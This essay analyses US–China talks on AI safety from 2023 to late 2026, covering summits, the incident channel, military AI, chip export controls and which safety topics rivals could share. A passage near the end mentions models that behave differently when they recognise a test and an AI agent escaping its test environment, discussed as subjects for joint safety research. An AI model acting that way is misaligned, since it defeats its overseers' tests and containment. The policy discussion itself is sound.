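Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. But on 16 November, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Two months earlier, China had declined to sign the declaration of the Seoul summit on military AI, which contained a similar provision. Xi may have found it easier to make the promise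 to one rival than to sign a long document drafted by many countries.

The Lima statement has no means of verification, and neither side gave up much. A leader who delegated a nuclear launch to a machine would lose control over the country's most important decision, so both had good reason to avoid this whatever the other did. The statement still has some value because officials on each side can cite it if their own generals propose more automation. It also shows that the two presidents could agree on a point about nuclear weapons while their nuclear talks were suspended.

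### The agreement of September 2026

Trump's second administration began with a trade war, and AI safety returned to the agenda only after a tariff truce in late 2025. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). But Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the administration had recently sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI.

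The first AI talks of Trump's second term took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a trade negotiation. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mainly about economics and trade and covers AI in one sentence at the end. Bessent led the American side, and He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of trade talks, led the Chinese side. Less than two weeks earlier, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

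Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump publicly opposed new rules. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that, on the morning of his Washington summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

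Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed as the summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement. That remained true after the two governments published their accounts, because each issued its own list of results and there was no joint text to sign. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side. They match closely, with a few differences:

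| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **New channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, yet the Chinese government kept its usual one. The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could matter if officials ever have to decide which systems the safety channel covers, since many people use "superintelligence" only for machines far more capable than humans.

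Neither text defines an incident or mentions the protocol on terrorists that Bessent had described in May. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that no public statement explains who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), AI is the seventh item, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas. A separate paragraph covers a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces, so the AI channel is apparently not military.

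A workable channel would need a definition of a critical incident. GCSP suggests that governments could include the theft of a model, a harmful autonomous cyberattack or a serious loss of control, and require companies to report such incidents within about 72 hours. That deadline would suit an investigation, but it would be much too slow if an American AI agent were breaking into a Chinese power company and Chinese officials had to decide within an hour whether they were under attack.

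### The Shenzhen summit

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected three things from the dialogue: exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and the direct channel for serious incidents (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

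According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to stay under human control. The Chinese account does not mention military AI or a session of the AI dialogue, although the Chinese government had promised one for that month. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Afterwards he said the two leaders agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details.

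The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

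Bessent's words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), support two different rules. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Many warships have guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first rule would forbid this, but the second would probably allow it. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a commander approves each target or only switches the system on in the morning.

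| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| **Human control over the use of nuclear weapons** | Both governments' written accounts, November 2024 |
| **A regular AI dialogue** | Both governments' written accounts, September 2026 |
| **A channel for AI incidents** | Both governments' written accounts, September 2026 |
| **Exchanging methods of testing models** | Bessent's prepared speech, November 2026 |
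| **AI always under human control** | Xi's remarks in the Chinese account, November 2026 |
| **"Joint guardrails"** | Trump's spoken remarks, November 2026 |
| **Humans involved in military decisions made with AI** | Bessent's television interview, November 2026 |

Xi may well have said what Bessent reported, and spoken understandings can matter. But Chinese officers have no published text to follow, and without one a later American government could not show that China had broken its word. Even a written rule would be hard to check, because nobody outside a command post can see whether a person or a program chose the target.

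The two governments have also used the same words for different things before. After the Beijing summit in May, both announced a relationship of "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two accounts and concluded that the Americans were promoting deals and the Chinese a doctrine. She called this a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity helps at a summit, but it would be dangerous in an agreement about when an autonomous weapon may fire.

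### Competition in the same months

Both governments kept restricting each other's technology while they arranged talks on AI safety. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. A rule covering chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that chips and export controls remained in dispute despite the meeting's warm tone.

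In late October the American government banned the products of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, from its own computers. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites an official notice requiring civilian agencies to remove the products and stop buying them because of risks to data and supply chains. The ban does not cover private companies, and Microsoft and Amazon have offered Chinese models to their American customers.

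The United States has also organised its allies. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the early signatories, and India joined in February 2026. The declaration is not legally binding. It is mainly meant to reduce the signatories' dependence on suppliers that might cut them off, in practice mostly China.

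China can also apply pressure, because it supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, metals used in many motors, sensors and weapons. It restricted exports of them in 2025 in response to American tariffs. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Americans were still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026. Chinese officials have also discouraged companies from buying some American chips, partly to give domestic chipmakers a market.

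### How chip controls work

Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Officials identify these chips mainly by a score called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Chips that score 4,800 or more are subject to the strictest licensing. In January 2026 the Commerce Department created an intermediate group for chips that score below 21,000 and stay within a limit on memory speed. It considers each application for these chips separately.

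| Chip | Operations per second × bits | Score | Treatment for China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H20, designed for the Chinese market** | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | Below the main threshold, but needs a licence under a separate decision |
| **A100, from 2020** | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | Case by case |
| **H200** | 989 × 16 | About 15,800 | Case by case |
| **B200** | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | Licence normally refused |

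Companies have an incentive to design around any such threshold. The first rule also set a threshold for how fast a chip could exchange data with others, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. The government changed the rule in 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it runs trained models well.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which includes nearly all advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the machinery for producing chips, restrict its sale to China as well. The limits on machinery matter more in the long run than those on finished chips, because Chinese factories struggle to make enough good chips without the best machines.

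Until 2026 the export controls covered moving a chip from one country to another, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chip over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The rule of 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To enforce it, officials will have to identify the customers of foreign data centres, who can hide behind shell companies.

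It is hard to measure how much the controls have slowed China. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. But benchmarks do not measure how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all foreign computing power. This forecast is better evidence than the benchmark scores, although Moonshot has an interest in making the new rule look harmful.

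### Do the controls help or hinder a deal?

Supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls give the United States something to trade. Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The United States could offer chips in return for limits on dangerous AI, and attach conditions to the chips, such as the registers and location checks described in the previous section.

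The opposing argument is that controls remove each side's reason for a deal. A country that expects to stay ahead has less need to accept limits, and Bessent told his interviewer that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. Bessent said in the same interview that China had ordered few H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it was developing its own. Once China has enough of its own chips, it will have little need for American licences, and an international register based on a few known factories will be harder to run.

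The formula for relative gains, U = V − k(W − V), shows why both arguments can be right. Suppose a limit on advanced AI is worth 5 to the United States but −1 to China, which would have to stay in second place. China refuses. If the United States adds chips worth 4 to China, and China cares only about its own gain, that gain becomes 3 and China signs. The United States still comes out ahead, so it signs too.

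If the controls hurt China more, so that lifting them is worth 8, China would gain 7 from the deal. If k is 3 for the United States, it values the deal at 5 − 3 × (7 − 5), or −1, and refuses. With these numbers, a deal is possible only if lifting the controls is worth more than 1 and less than about 7.7 to China. Below that range China has no reason to accept, and above it the United States refuses because China would gain too much more than it would.

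The truce of late 2025 is the one example of a trade. The United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export controls to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, and China suspended its newest controls on rare earths. Export controls can therefore be a bargaining tool, but the United States used this rule to get minerals. Neither government has publicly offered to change chip controls in return for a commitment on AI safety.

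Controls also affect how other countries interpret American talk of safety. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that measures in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its restrictions whatever happened in the talks, and thought this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Some of this is propaganda, but a Chinese official who believed it would see little point in revealing a safety problem to the United States.

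### Which safety topics can rivals share?

Some exchanges on AI safety would help a rival more than others. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, who included Robert Trager and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, tried to sort them in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They proposed judging each area of research by four risks:

1. The work might make dangerous AI abilities more advanced everywhere.
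2. It might help the rival catch up or get ahead.
3. It might reveal sensitive information.
4. It might give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a weakness in shared software.

They applied these tests to verification methods, shared protocols, technical infrastructure and model evaluations. Verification methods and protocols looked most suitable. A device that confirms how many chips a data centre is using does not improve anyone's model, and both sides will trust it more if they designed it together. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a laboratory should take when a model behaves dangerously, and officials can write them without describing any particular system.

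Evaluations carry more risk. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, researchers need questions and answers that are themselves dangerous. A rival who sees a detailed result also learns what the model can do and perhaps how to get it to do it. People who help build shared infrastructure may learn how to attack it.

The study compares areas of research by expert judgement and does not measure what happened in real exchanges, so its results are a starting point for officials. The results also depend on exactly what governments share. For example, two governments could safely compare how long they test a model and who signs the report, even if they kept the test questions secret. To judge from his speech, this is roughly what Bessent meant by "best practices".

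Speakers at a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, which China Daily covered, mostly made suggestions of this kind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on loss of control, including how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test and how to build enclosures that contain them. Each country would benefit if the other's models stayed under control, so relative gains are less of a problem. But the work carries some risk, because a method for detecting that a model is hiding an ability may also help developers bring that ability out.

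The incident channel raises the same trade-off. A useful warning might have to include how an AI agent escaped its test environment, which could help the rival's hackers. Kyle Chan of Brookings therefore recommended "selective sharing", starting with limited information, some of it already public. James Lewis, a former American negotiator, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate limits. He preferred standards and guidelines.

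Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested a different order to the Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, he wanted countries to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and then build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alert system, which is easier for them because it requires neither limits nor inspectors. Nothing the two governments have announced covers verification, which Bucknall and colleagues considered among the safest topics.

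### Insulated from rivalry, or part of a truce?

Bessent claimed after Shenzhen that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. Events that autumn partly support him. The United States banned DeepSeek from government computers and tightened its chip controls within a month, yet Xi did not cancel the meeting or withdraw from the dialogue. China kept talking in 2026 despite measures aimed directly at its AI industry, whereas in 2021 Wang Yi had treated general hostility as a reason to limit cooperation.

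One explanation is that China wants these talks more than it wanted the climate talks. It likes to appear as the responsible power on AI, and the meetings give it a chance to ask for chips. Another is that neither government has had to give anything up so far. The arrangement does not limit their models, provide for inspections or even define an incident, so they have little reason to walk out.

The talks are also closely tied to the trade truce. The same officials negotiate tariffs and AI at the same summits, and China published the results in one list. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so progress depends heavily on what he wants from Xi at any given time. The leaders extended the truce by only two months in September, and AsiaOne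 expects the truce's future to depend on their next meeting, in Miami in mid-December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as tests of the détente.

Taiwan is the greater danger. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi praised cooperation on drugs, illegal migrants and online fraud, asked for more cooperation on AI, and then warned the United States to avoid major disruption over Taiwan. In August 2022, China suspended cooperation on several subjects, including drugs, illegal migrants and cross-border crime, and it could easily do the same with AI in another crisis.

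The talks have therefore survived ordinary competition over technology, but they have not faced a crisis like those that stopped the climate talks and the New START inspections. The evidence so far suggests that they need a political truce but can continue while the two countries compete over chips. Washington and Beijing could make the talks more durable by assigning the work to technical staff who meet on a fixed schedule, whatever the presidents are doing. Chan and Sheehan both hoped the November round would produce a regular dialogue, and Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the calm last.

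A channel for short warnings only would have the best chance in a crisis, like the missile launch notices between the United States and Russia. But China has sometimes declined to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel will need people on both sides with orders to answer during a dispute, and by early December 2026 neither government had said who they would be.
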